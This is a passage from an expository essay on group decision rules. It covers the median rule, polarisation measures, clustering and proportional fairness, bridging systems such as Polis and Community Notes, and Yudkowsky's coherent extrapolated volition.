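The median rule extends Kemeny's rule to such cases. It chooses the consistent set of judgements that has the fewest total disagreements with the members. The committee has four consistent sets to choose from.

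| Unsafe? | Traffic will grow? | Build? | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 |
| Yes | No | No | 14 |
| No | No | No | 17 |

Under this rule, the group therefore decides to build, which overrides the five-to-four majority against building rather than a larger majority on one of the premises. The four members who want to build agree with every part of the result. The other five each disagree with two parts, which accounts for all ten disagreements. As with the ordinary median, the total does not show how disagreement is distributed among the members.

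Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, prove that the median rule is the only one that meets three conditions, provided members can hold a varied enough set of views. The first condition builds on a principle called supermajority efficiency. To compare two consistent views, we count, for every size, how many majorities of at least that size each view agrees with. If one view agrees with at least as many at every size and more at some size, the group should not adopt the other. The condition also requires this to hold when the group treats several decisions, such as its committee appointments in successive years, as one large decision.

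The second condition, reinforcement, is the same as Young and Levenglick's consistency. The third, continuity, rules out sudden jumps in the result when the members' views change very slightly. The first and third conditions together imply that the rule gives each majority a score that rises with its size, and chooses the consistent view with the best total. Reinforcement then implies that the score is proportional to the margin of votes.

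Monjardet's example shows why the last step matters. Of the two leading rankings, cbad agrees with more majorities of five or more, but badc agrees with more majorities of four or more, so supermajority efficiency doesn't settle which is better. The median rule adds up the margins. Where the two rankings differ, badc overrules one majority of five to two, a margin of 3, while cbad overrules two majorities of four to three, whose margins total only 2, so cbad wins. If all majorities counted almost equally, whatever their size, badc would win.

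This is also a defence of majority rule. When majorities contradict each other, it is unclear what a believer in majority rule should want. Nehring and Pivato (2019) argue in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* that larger supermajorities must override smaller ones. This seems a natural extension of the idea that the larger number should prevail, but this principle alone rarely determines the outcome. To arrive at the median rule, we must also assume that margins count in proportion to their size.

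The case for reinforcement depends on what the group is looking for. Nehring and Pivato distinguish a compromise, which accommodates each member's views as far as possible, from a consensus, which an impartial observer would find best supported. If the aim is compromise, each disagreement is a burden on a member. A view that minimises the burden in each half of a group also minimises it in the whole group, so reinforcement is hard to reject. An observer who treats the judgements as evidence has less reason to accept it. Suppose one half of the group is unanimous on an issue and the other half is almost evenly split. The whole group then has a clear majority but is not unanimous, and the observer might draw a different conclusion from the whole than from either half. When the aim is consensus, Nehring and Pivato propose replacing reinforcement with the condition that a given change of opinion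 in one part of the group has the same effect whatever the rest think.

Yes/no judgements also have a kind of mean. In an example from *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker, 2014), ten teachers divide three students into a higher and a lower group, neither of which may be empty. The students get seven, seven and six votes for the higher group, so majority voting would put all three there and leave the lower group empty. The mean rule puts students in the higher group if they have more votes than the average, which is 6.7, so the third student goes into the lower group. Duddy and colleagues derive this rule from conditions like those that single out the Borda count.

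Using the average number of votes as the cutoff makes sense for sorting students by ability, which is relative, but is less suitable for deciding what is true. If four propositions had nine, nine, six and one votes out of ten, the average would be 6.25. The group would reject the third because its six votes fall below the average, even though most members accept it and nothing forces the group to overrule them.

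### Who writes the list?

The median rule counts disagreements, so its result can depend on which propositions are on the list, even when no judge changes their mind. The three judges' views produce a tie, with four disagreements in total for liability and four for each of the two views that reject one premise and so find the defendant not liable. Suppose the clerk adds a fourth proposition, that the defendant must pay damages, which is true exactly when the defendant is liable. The total rises to six for liability and five for each of the other two views, so the defendant wins. If the clerk instead removes liability and damages, leaving only the two premises, the result is that the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, so the defendant loses.

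Adding a proposition that repeats another has the same effect as giving the original more weight. Nehring and Pivato accept that equal weights for premises and conclusions would look "quite arbitrary", and extend their rule to allow different weights. The extremes are voting only on the premises, which gives the conclusion no weight, and voting only on the conclusion. The theorem then holds only under further restrictions on which collective views are possible, and it does not determine what the weights should be.

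The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. The three judges are so evenly balanced that any difference in weight decides the verdict. For the bridge committee, the result changes only if the conclusion counts more than three times as much as each premise. A committee can easily check whether the result is the same for all the weights its members consider reasonable. If it is, they don't need to agree on which weights to use.

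Equal weights are easier to justify for rankings, because all the pairs are of the same kind. But the list of options can still affect the result, especially under the Borda count. Suppose again that five members want abc and four want bac, so a beats b by 14 points to 13. Someone then proposes a slightly worse version of b, which every member ranks just below the original. Now b beats a by 22 points to 19, although no member has changed how they rank a against b. Kemeny's rule still puts a first, since five of the nine members share the same ranking.

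A court that must publish its reasons has grounds to give the premises more weight, since later courts may rely on them. A committee that only has to pay out a sum may care more about the conclusion. In both cases, members should settle the list and the weights before they know how the others will vote.

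## Clusters: describing a divided group by several positions

Every rule so far gives a group one position, whether that is a figure, a ranking or a set of judgements. The two-camp committee could instead report two positions and the number of members in each camp. But this works only if a group has camps, and a wide range of views doesn't prove that camps exist.

### Spread and polarisation

Suppose the four lowest members of the evenly spread committee all move to 25 and the four highest to 75, while the middle member stays at 50. The members are now closer together on average, so the spread of opinion has fallen. But nearly everyone now belongs to one of two camps, so the committee is more polarised.

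Esteban and Ray designed a measure that separates the two. It assumes that people feel more alienated from others the further apart they are, and that this feeling is stronger if more people share their own position. If nᵢ members want the amount yᵢ, polarisation is the sum, over every ordered pair of positions, of

nᵢ^(1+α) × nⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The number α determines how much it matters that others share one's position. If α is 0, the formula measures spread by adding up the distances between members, counting each pair twice. Esteban and Ray's axioms limit α to about 1.6. One axiom requires polarisation to rise when equal numbers of members move from the middle to each of two equal groups at the ends. Many empirical studies use an α of 1.

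With that value, the low camp of the two-camp committee contributes 5² × 4 × 80 = 8,000 and the high camp 4² × 5 × 80 = 6,400, for a total of 14,400. In the evenly spread committee, no two members share a position, so every n is 1 and polarisation equals spread.

| Committee | Spread (α = 0) | Polarisation (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Four at 25, one at 50, four at 75 | 2,000 | 7,400 |
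| Two camps | 3,200 | 14,400 |

*Polarization* (Duclos, Esteban and Ray, 2004) used data from 21 countries to show that ranking countries by polarisation can often give a different order from ranking them by inequality.

A weakness of the original measure is that it treats members as sharing a position only if their figures are identical. If the five low members want 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the four high members want 87, 89, 91 and 93, the group still clearly has two camps, but the measure drops from 14,400 to 3,280.

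*Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) gives a similar example with three equal groups. The middle group splits in two, and the halves move almost next to the outer groups. This empties the middle, yet the measure falls when α is 1. Squaring the distances corrects this ranking and still satisfies the axioms. According to the paper, the original theorem excluded such formulas only because it treated people as infinitely divisible.

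Even with squaring, the small differences within the two camps would lower the committee's score by 78%. We therefore need to decide which figures are close enough to count as one position before we measure polarisation.

### k-means and k-medians

K-means and k-medians are two common methods for grouping figures. Both need the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. They start with *k* centres, which can be any figures. Each member joins the nearest centre, and then each centre moves to the mean of its members' figures (in k-means) or to their median (in k-medians). These two steps repeat until nobody changes cluster.

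Here is k-means on the evenly spread committee, with centres that start at 10 and 20.

| Round | Low cluster | High cluster | New centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 to 90 | 10 and 55 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 | 40 to 90 | 20 and 65 |
| 3 | 10 to 40 | 50 to 90 | 25 and 70 |
| 4 | 10 to 40 | 50 to 90 | No change |

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between members and their centres, because the mean is the point that minimises it. Likewise, neither step of k-medians can increase the total distance. The process therefore always ends, but it may not find the best division, so analysts usually run it from many starting points. If the centres start at 80 and 90 instead, the member at 50 ends up in the low cluster.

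With two centres, k-medians cuts the total distance for the two-camp committee from 320 to 0. It also cuts the total for the evenly spread committee from 200 to 100, even though that committee has no camps. Both methods produce as many clusters as we ask for, so getting two clusters is not evidence that the group has two camps.

### How many clusters are there?

The total distance keeps falling as we add clusters, until every member has a separate centre, so we can't choose the number of clusters by looking for the smallest total. For the evenly spread committee, the total is 200 with one centre, 100 with two, 60 with three and 50 with four.

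A common approach is to stop adding centres when the total distance no longer falls by much. On the two-camp committee we would stop at two, since the total is already 0. But we might also stop at two or three on the evenly spread committee, so we need to compare the fall with what we would expect if there were no camps. For people spread evenly along a line, two centres halve the total distance and three reduce it to about a third, which means that halving the total is not evidence of two camps.

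Another common test, the silhouette score, compares each member's average distance from the rest of their cluster with their average distance from the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means the clusters are perfectly separate, and 0 means a member fits either cluster equally well. The two-camp committee scores 1. The evenly spread committee averages 0.54, which many analysts would accept as reasonable evidence of clusters. The member at 50 scores 0 because their average distance from both clusters is 25.

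Repeating the analysis with different starting points, or with a few members left out, also helps, because real camps should reappear each time. On the evenly spread committee, changing the starting point alone can move the boundary.

### Electing representatives

Describing a group by several positions is much like electing several people to represent it. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, wanted a body that would be representative when it deliberated as well as when it voted. Their rule treats the elected member whom a voter ranks highest as that voter's representative, and chooses the body that gives voters the greatest total satisfaction, measured in Borda points. Byrka, Skowron and Sornat (2017) note in *Proportional Approval Voting, Harmonic k-median, and Negative Association* that minimising the total distance between voters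 and their representatives instead gives k-medians.

For the two-camp committee, a body of two would have one representative at 10 and one at 90. The first would need five votes and the second four, because with equal votes the smaller camp would have as much power as the larger. A related method, Monroe's rule, requires each representative to stand for roughly the same number of voters. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) compares Monroe's rule and Chamberlin and Courant's rule to ways of placing public facilities. Under Chamberlin and Courant's rule, a facility can serve any number of people, while under Monroe's, all facilities have the same limited capacity.

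Minimising total distance can leave a sizeable minority without a centre of its own. Suppose nine households live along a road, three at the 10 km mark, three at 15, and one each at 60, 80 and 100, and the council can build three parks. With parks at 10, 15 and 80, the total distance is 40 km. But under k-medians, the six households at 10 and 15 share one park and the three scattered households have the other two, which reduces the total to 35 km. If the shared park is at 10, the three households at 15 have to travel, although they are a third of the population and there are three parks.

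This example is adapted from Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019). *Proportionally Fair Clustering* proposes a guarantee against such results. If *n* people share *k* centres, any group of at least *n*/*k* people can object if they would all be closer to some other possible centre. A choice is proportionally fair if no group can object. Here three households are enough to object, so the households at 15 can claim a park. Parks at 10, 15 and 80 are fair because only two households have any distance to travel, which is too few to object.

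To find such a choice, Chen and colleagues draw a circle around every possible centre and expand all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains *n*/*k* people who don't yet have a centre, they open the centre of that circle and assign those people to it. Circles around open centres keep growing, and anyone without a centre joins the first one whose circle reaches them. On the road, this opens parks at 10 and 15 immediately, and one at 80 when the circles reach a radius of 20 km.

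On a line, a perfectly fair choice always exists, but in general it may not. Suppose three people can have one park, at any of three sites. Each person lives 1 km from one site, 2 km from another and 4 km from the third, with the order rotated from person to person, as in a majority cycle. Wherever the park is, two of the three could halve their distance by moving it. Chen and colleagues use two such groups, far apart and sharing three parks, to show that no method can always be perfectly fair. Their own method guarantees that no large enough group could all get more than about 2.41 times closer. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) uses a computer search to prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.15.

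The guarantee can still leave a large minority without a centre. On the two-camp committee with two centres, *n*/*k* is 4.5, so an objection needs five members and the high camp has only four. Centres at 10 and 12 would therefore count as fair. Cookson and colleagues also discuss a lower threshold, the Droop quota, under which a group needs more than *n*/(*k* + 1) members. Here that means more than three, so the high camp could claim a centre.

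The guarantee also doesn't give larger groups more centres. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) gives the example of 10,000 people in one place and 1,000 in another. Once each place has one centre, nobody has an objection, however the remaining centres are allocated. This doesn't matter in a description, which can state the size of each group, but it matters in a council where seats are votes. Byrka and colleagues solve this by weighting each person's distances to the centres. The distance to the nearest centre counts in full, the second nearest counts for half, the third for a third, and so on. If people care only whether a representative comes from their own camp, this rule divides nine seats five to four between the two camps.

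How bad it is for k-medians to neglect the households at 15 depends on whether representation is for groups or for individuals. The thesis *Proportional representation* contrasts Michael Dummett's proposal, which protects groups that hold minority opinions, with Chamberlin and Courant's idea that each voter has a claim to be represented as well as possible. The three households at 15 have a strong complaint as a group. But each of them is only 5 km from a park, whereas the fair choice leaves two households 20 km away, so someone who cares about individuals could reasonably prefer k-medians.

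### When only one action is possible

Some groups can act on several positions at once. A town can build several parks, and an AI developer can train separate models for separate groups of users. But the committee's treasurer can pay out only one budget.

Proportional fairness is little help with a single centre, because only the whole group is large enough to object and no minority is protected. Under the Droop quota, any majority can object, which rules out everything except 10 for the two-camp committee. If the camps can't find a figure that both accept, they could follow the larger camp, draw lots weighted by camp size, take turns, or bargain. The table compares the first three options with choosing the mean.

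| Method | Budget | Average distance, low members | Average distance, high members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger camp | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Lottery | 10 with probability 5/9, otherwise 90 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| Turns over nine years | 10 in five years, 90 in four | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| Mean | 45.6 | 35.6 | 44.4 |

The lottery, turns and the mean are equally good for every member if harm is proportional to distance. If harm grows with the square of distance, everyone does better with the mean. If harm levels off as distance grows, as with the half-built bridge, everyone does better with the lottery or with turns, because the committee never pays for something useless.

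The simplest way to hold the lottery is to draw one member's name and adopt that member's figure. Members can't gain by lying, because their report matters only if their name is drawn, and then they get what they asked for. This method also avoids the need to identify clusters. But it suits a group split into camps much better than one whose views are evenly spread. On the evenly spread committee, no member would do better on average under the lottery than under the median of 50, and seven would do worse. A lottery is also hard to defend when the stakes are high and the decision is final, because the losers get nothing from having had a fair chance.

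Taking turns removes most of the luck, but it only works for repeated decisions that the next camp can reverse. Alternating between 10 and 90 might suit a programme of events, but a department that did the same would have to keep hiring and dismissing staff.

Choosing the larger of two clusters is majority rule, but choosing the largest of three can produce a budget that most members oppose. Suppose three members want a budget of 10, two want 20 and four want 90. If we count three clusters, the largest is at 90, although five of the nine members want 20 or less. If we group the members who want 10 or 20 into one cluster, that cluster is the larger of the two. A lottery weighted by cluster size gives 90 a four-in-nine chance either way.

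The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the project then gets nothing, the low members are only 10 away from what they want, so they will reject any budget above 20. If it gets last year's budget, and that was 10, they get what they want without negotiating.

A lottery could serve as a more neutral fallback. If harm grows with the square of the distance from a member's preferred budget, both camps would prefer any budget between about 31 and 63 to drawing lots. John Nash's bargaining solution selects the deal with the largest product of gains. When the gains of all nine members are multiplied, the product is largest at a budget of 45.6, which is again the mean. Unlike the other methods, bargaining also allows trades, so the low camp might accept a larger budget in return for something it cares about more.

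### Who draws the boundaries?

Once clusters affect decisions, people have a reason to fight over them. *Metric Distortion under Group-Fair Objectives* (Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues, 2024) studies the goal of minimizing the worst-off group's average distance. For the two-camp committee, this goal gives a budget of 50, whatever the sizes of the camps.

An example adapted from their proof shows that the boundaries between groups can change the result. On a committee of twelve, three members want a budget of 10, six want 50 and three want 90, and the options are 30 and 70. Suppose the three members at 90 form one group, and each of three other groups contains one member at 10 and two at 50. With a budget of 30, the worst-off group is 60 away on average, but with 70 it is only 33.3 away, so 70 wins. If the three members at 10 form a group instead, and those at 90 are split evenly among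 the other three groups, 30 wins, even though every member still wants the same budget as before.

One safeguard is to ignore the groups and choose the option with the smallest total distance. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that the worst-off group's average distance is then at most three times the smallest possible, however people are divided into groups. This guarantee is weak, but it may be preferable to a dispute over who belongs to which group.

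Members may also form factions to gain influence. If every cluster gets the same number of turns, a camp can gain by splitting in two. If the largest cluster decides, small camps can gain by merging. Neither tactic works if each cluster's turns or lottery chances are proportional to its number of members, so weighting people is safer than weighting clusters.

*Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (2024) shows that if members care about who else is in their cluster, there may be no stable division, even approximately. No matter how we divide the members, some group large enough to form its own cluster may be far better off breaking away.

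A cluster's position can also misrepresent some of its members. When k-means divides the evenly spread committee, it puts the member at 50 in a cluster whose centre is 70, although the median of the whole committee is 50. A report on clusters should therefore include the range of views within each one, and members should have the chance to say that they don't endorse their cluster's position.

Formal guarantees don't always help dissenters either. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) define a minimum guarantee for any large enough group of voters who all approve of the same candidate. It requires only that at least one of those voters approves of somebody on the elected committee. They also propose a stronger version, partly because the basic one is so weak.

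Finally, clusters describe what people thought about certain questions at a certain time. If seats or turns belong to a cluster, its members have a reason to keep the label after their views change. Lebanon, for example, divides its parliamentary seats among religious communities, but has not held a full census since 1932. A budget committee can avoid outdated labels by asking for new figures every year and never recording who belonged to which cluster.

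## Acting only on what all camps accept

A group could adopt only the positions that all its camps accept and take no position on anything else. The two-camp committee's only collective position would then be that the budget should be between 10 and 90. The attraction is that nobody can act in the group's name against the wishes of a whole camp. Several online systems now use versions of this idea, which is called bridging because it favours what people on both sides of a divide accept.

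### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source web application for large consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software then places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and uses k-means to divide them into two to five groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula that Polis uses to find common ground. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member would agree with a statement:

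(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted yet and keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate.

Suppose a consultation has a group of 70 people and a group of 30, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Large group | Small group | Overall support | Score |
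|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 68 of 70 agree | 3 of 30 agree | 71% | 69/72 × 4/32 = 0.12 |
| Statement B | 45 of 70 agree | 20 of 30 agree | 65% | 46/72 × 21/32 = 0.42 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B scores much higher because most of each group accepts it.

However, a high score doesn't always mean that most of each group agrees. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine that 60 of the same 100 people support a statement. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, the product is 0.36 if 60% of each group agrees, but 0.43 if all 30 people in the small group agree and only 30 of the 70 in the large group do. Polis therefore gives a higher score to the statement that most of the large group does not support.

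Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. This fits acting only on what all camps accept better than multiplying the groups' approval rates does, because high approval in one group cannot make up for low approval in another.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis followed Taiwan's Sunflower Movement, mass protests in 2014. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the government asked a community of civic technologists to create a way to consult the public about new laws. They first tested this process, vTaiwan, in August 2015 on the question of how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber.

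Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments. Moderators removed unclear and repetitive comments, and Polis dropped anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 comments. Polis divided these participants into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Both groups wanted safe rides, liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxis.

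These points helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting of Uber, taxi organisations and ministries. The online magazine Shareable reports that Uber agreed to review its insurance with the transport minister and to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. The ministry later revised several regulations.

Some of the common ground was bland. The anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but agreed that regulation should be fair. Hardly anyone opposes fair regulation, and each side can take it to mean the rules it already wanted. A score that depends on agreement in every group rewards people for leaving out whatever the groups disagree about.

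Shared statements can be specific enough to act on, as the demand for insurance was for Uber. Even vague agreement can start a negotiation. In a transcript on SayIt, a facilitator describes showing the points of consensus to each party and asking whether it would compromise. A taxi fleet offered to launch a new class of taxis to compete with Uber if the government changed its pricing rules, and the minister agreed. The parties made these concessions while bargaining with a minister in the room, so the consensus probably shaped the agenda more than the terms of the deal.

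It also did not end the conflict. Uber complained in a later statement, *Service Continues*, that the transport ministry had proposed new rules for rental cars without including Uber or its drivers in the discussions.

Moats and Tseng also doubt that there were two groups. On the map of participants, they see one large spectrum with two poles, which the software cut in half. If they are right, a score based on the two halves depends partly on an arbitrary boundary. The boundary matters less for statements that almost everyone accepts, because they will score well wherever it falls.

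Blair and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by dividing the participants in many ways. To score a statement, they split the participants into those who accept and those who reject another statement, and check how much support the first statement has on both sides. They repeat this for every other statement and take the average. In one version, the score depends on how many people support the statement and how much those supporters disagree about the other statements. They found that their scores changed much less than Polis's when some votes were missing.

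Missing votes are common in large consultations. Warren County government's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes a month-long Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. On average, each person voted on about 125 ideas, or 3% of the total. Polis fills in each missing vote with the statement's average vote before it forms groups.

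### Community Notes

The social network X uses bridging to decide which corrections to display under misleading posts. Volunteers write the corrections, called notes, and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X, then called Twitter, used majority rule until March 2022, when it began to require agreement between people with different points of view. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) finds that the change reduced polarisation. Meta has since adopted the same approach and says on its *Community Notes* page that it looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree.

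Unlike Polis, X does not sort people into groups. It uses the ratings to place every rater and every note on a line, so that people who judge notes alike end up close together. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the model:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The last term accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and only the remaining support counts towards the note's helpfulness.

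Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on the line and 20 are at −1, and all of them would give an average note 0.5. The 80 rate a new note helpful and the 20 rate it not helpful. Ignoring the penalties, the model fits these ratings perfectly if the note's position is 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0:

0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The note has 80% support, but its helpfulness score is 0. If all 100 people rated it helpful, its position would be 0 and its helpfulness score would be 0.5. X requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it applies some other checks.

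Few notes are published. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) puts the share at 9% on X and 6% at Meta. On X, notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduce resharing by 45–62%, but that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before the note appears. The share of notes that X rates helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that a published note can also disappear if new ratings make it lose its helpful status.

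The numbers are low partly because many notes have too few ratings, not only because raters disagree. The penalty on helpfulness works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note whose ratings are on average 0.5 higher than the rest of the model predicts therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. An extra "helpful" rating can even count against a note by lowering its average, if the rating is less than 0.40 above the model's prediction for that rater.

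Laprevotte suggests publishing a note if, on each side of the divide, it has at least as much support as several notes that X has already published, and no more opposition than they have. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications. A population sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. X could therefore probably publish more notes while still requiring agreement across the divide.

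X's model also accounts for only one divide. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that split people least along the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that split them most.

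This is not clearly a mistake, because a system that requires every camp's agreement should hold back notes that divide people over institutions. But with a single line, the system can't distinguish these notes from ones that people find unhelpful for other reasons. It also gives no credit to a note for winning agreement among people who share the same politics but differ in how much they trust public health agencies.

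### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI acting for humanity as a whole should not simply carry out people's current decisions. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is to have box B.

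Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky lists knowing more, thinking faster, being "more the people we wished we were" and having grown up further together. The condition about who we wished we were covers desires that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes to become someone who does not hate, his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

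Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how far we can rely on the result:

- Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You may be someone who would not want the banana if you got it, but would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance wish, while a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to you.

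Volitions are coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement opposes them. The strength of each wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The proposal includes no formula, but if wishes counted in proportion to their strength, each person in the minority would have to care more than six times as much as each person in the majority. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies this to animal cruelty. If a few people strongly oppose it and most others gain little from it, the few should be able to prevent it.

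Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves people far more choice than steering humanity into such a set. He also thinks spread, muddle and distance should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

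Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. With the two-camp committee, it might rule out budgets below 10 and above 90 and otherwise not intervene. In Arbital's example, people may coherently want not to be killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but differ about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the deaths and let people choose their own toppings.

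Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's wishes would converge, though the name "coherent extrapolated volition" can suggest that he did. In a later clarification quoted on LessWrong, an online forum, he says "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition is necessarily coherent. Where a volition could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open instead of choosing one. The 2004 text already allowed for the possibility that humanity wants nothing coherent at all.

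Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect more agreement after extrapolation. People often disagree because they are wrong about facts, or because of impulses they would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. These reasons do not show, however, that the two camps would ever agree on a budget.

Coherence is also a weaker condition than acceptance by every camp. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would form one coherent bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. As a safeguard, the 2004 proposal suggests that a single "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and approve or reject it, but not change it. The proposal does not rely on a list of protected rights because the programmers might choose the wrong ones.

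### What happens by default

If a group acts only on common ground, things stay as they are wherever there is none. On the two-camp committee, this keeps any existing budget from 10 to 90 in place, as the large majority in the 64 percent theorem does. It also favours whichever camp is closer to the default. As with bargaining, that is the low camp if the project gets nothing until everyone agrees, and the high camp if it gets 100 until then.

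Under Community Notes, a misleading post has no correction by default. This caution may keep bad notes out. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But it also leaves other misleading posts uncorrected, including when the raters agree but are too few. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of about 30,000 notes on health never gathered enough votes for a verdict either way.

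In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. He argued that humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably not converge, so the AI would do nothing while other groups went on building AI with other goals. Refusing to act would then leave the decision to whoever was less careful.

Yudkowsky defends inaction by arguing that an AI faced with chaotic wishes should fail visibly and safely rather than guess. This is persuasive for a very powerful AI whose mistakes could be permanent, but less so for a committee that can correct its budget next year. Yudkowsky also saw that people might be stuck with the programmers' original rules if changing them required near-unanimous agreement. Within two days, he revised the proposal so that a sufficiently strong win could rewrite the rules completely.

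Arbital answers that people with conflicting wishes can still be helped. If two friends ask for juice and you can carry only one kind, you can bring one that both like. If there is none, you can flip a coin to decide whose favourite to bring, choosing a kind that the other doesn't much mind. This fallback is sensible, but it is a second rule for cases where people disagree, so anyone who uses it is no longer acting only on what everyone accepts.

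A group can also change what happens when it fails to agree. Simmons, a mathematician at Portland Community College, describes two voting methods that involve chance. One uses automatic bargaining, and the other lets voters promise to approve a compromise if others do too. In simulations, supporters of the status quo could not block decisions, which they can do under other consensus methods. If disagreement leads to a lottery like the one in the previous section, neither camp can get its way by waiting.

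But a lottery is a dangerous fallback if the winner could do unlimited harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this point to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people would use total power to create a hell for everyone else, 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For everyone else, a random draw for dictator is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would accept almost any demand from the 1% to avoid it. A committee's lottery is much safer because the winner can't set a budget below 0 or above 100.

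### Who gets a veto?

In Polis, one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well, which the Computational Democracy Project presents as an advantage. Suppose Polis puts 95 people in one group and five in another. If all 95 support a statement and all five oppose it, its score is 96/97 × 1/7 = 0.14. A statement that 57 of the 95 and three of the five support scores higher, at 58/97 × 4/7 = 0.34, even though it has 60% support overall and the first has 95%.

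The five have this power only because Polis treats them as a group. If it divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50 based on some other issue, with all five opponents in one of them, the first statement would score 0.87 and the second 0.36. A minority whose members agree on little else is therefore less likely to have a veto, however strongly they object.

People can also use a veto strategically. Laprevotte cites simulations of Community Notes in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Others have shown that accounts can instead get notes approved by pretending to hold different views and then agreeing.

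The main defence of a veto is that without one, small camps may lose every time. This is a good reason to protect them from serious harm, but a weaker one for letting them block a decision they merely dislike. Yudkowsky's proposal makes this distinction by taking the strength of people's wishes into account. An AI that could read people's volitions might measure that strength reliably, but a consultation has to rely on what people report, and anyone who wants a veto has a reason to claim to care a great deal.

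Another option is to weight the groups by size. Blair and colleagues describe a family of scores for two groups that range from overall support to the approval rate in the less favourable group. One score in between takes the square root of each group's approval rate, averages the two roots weighted by group size, and squares the result. With groups of 95 and five, the statement that only the large group supports then scores 0.90, and the one with 60% support in both groups scores 0.60. The small group no longer has a veto, but the large group can again prevail when the small one is unanimously opposed, which bridging was meant to prevent.

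## What discussion does to a group's position

A veto, like every other rule, uses the views that members report. But committee members usually talk before they decide, and talking can change what they want.

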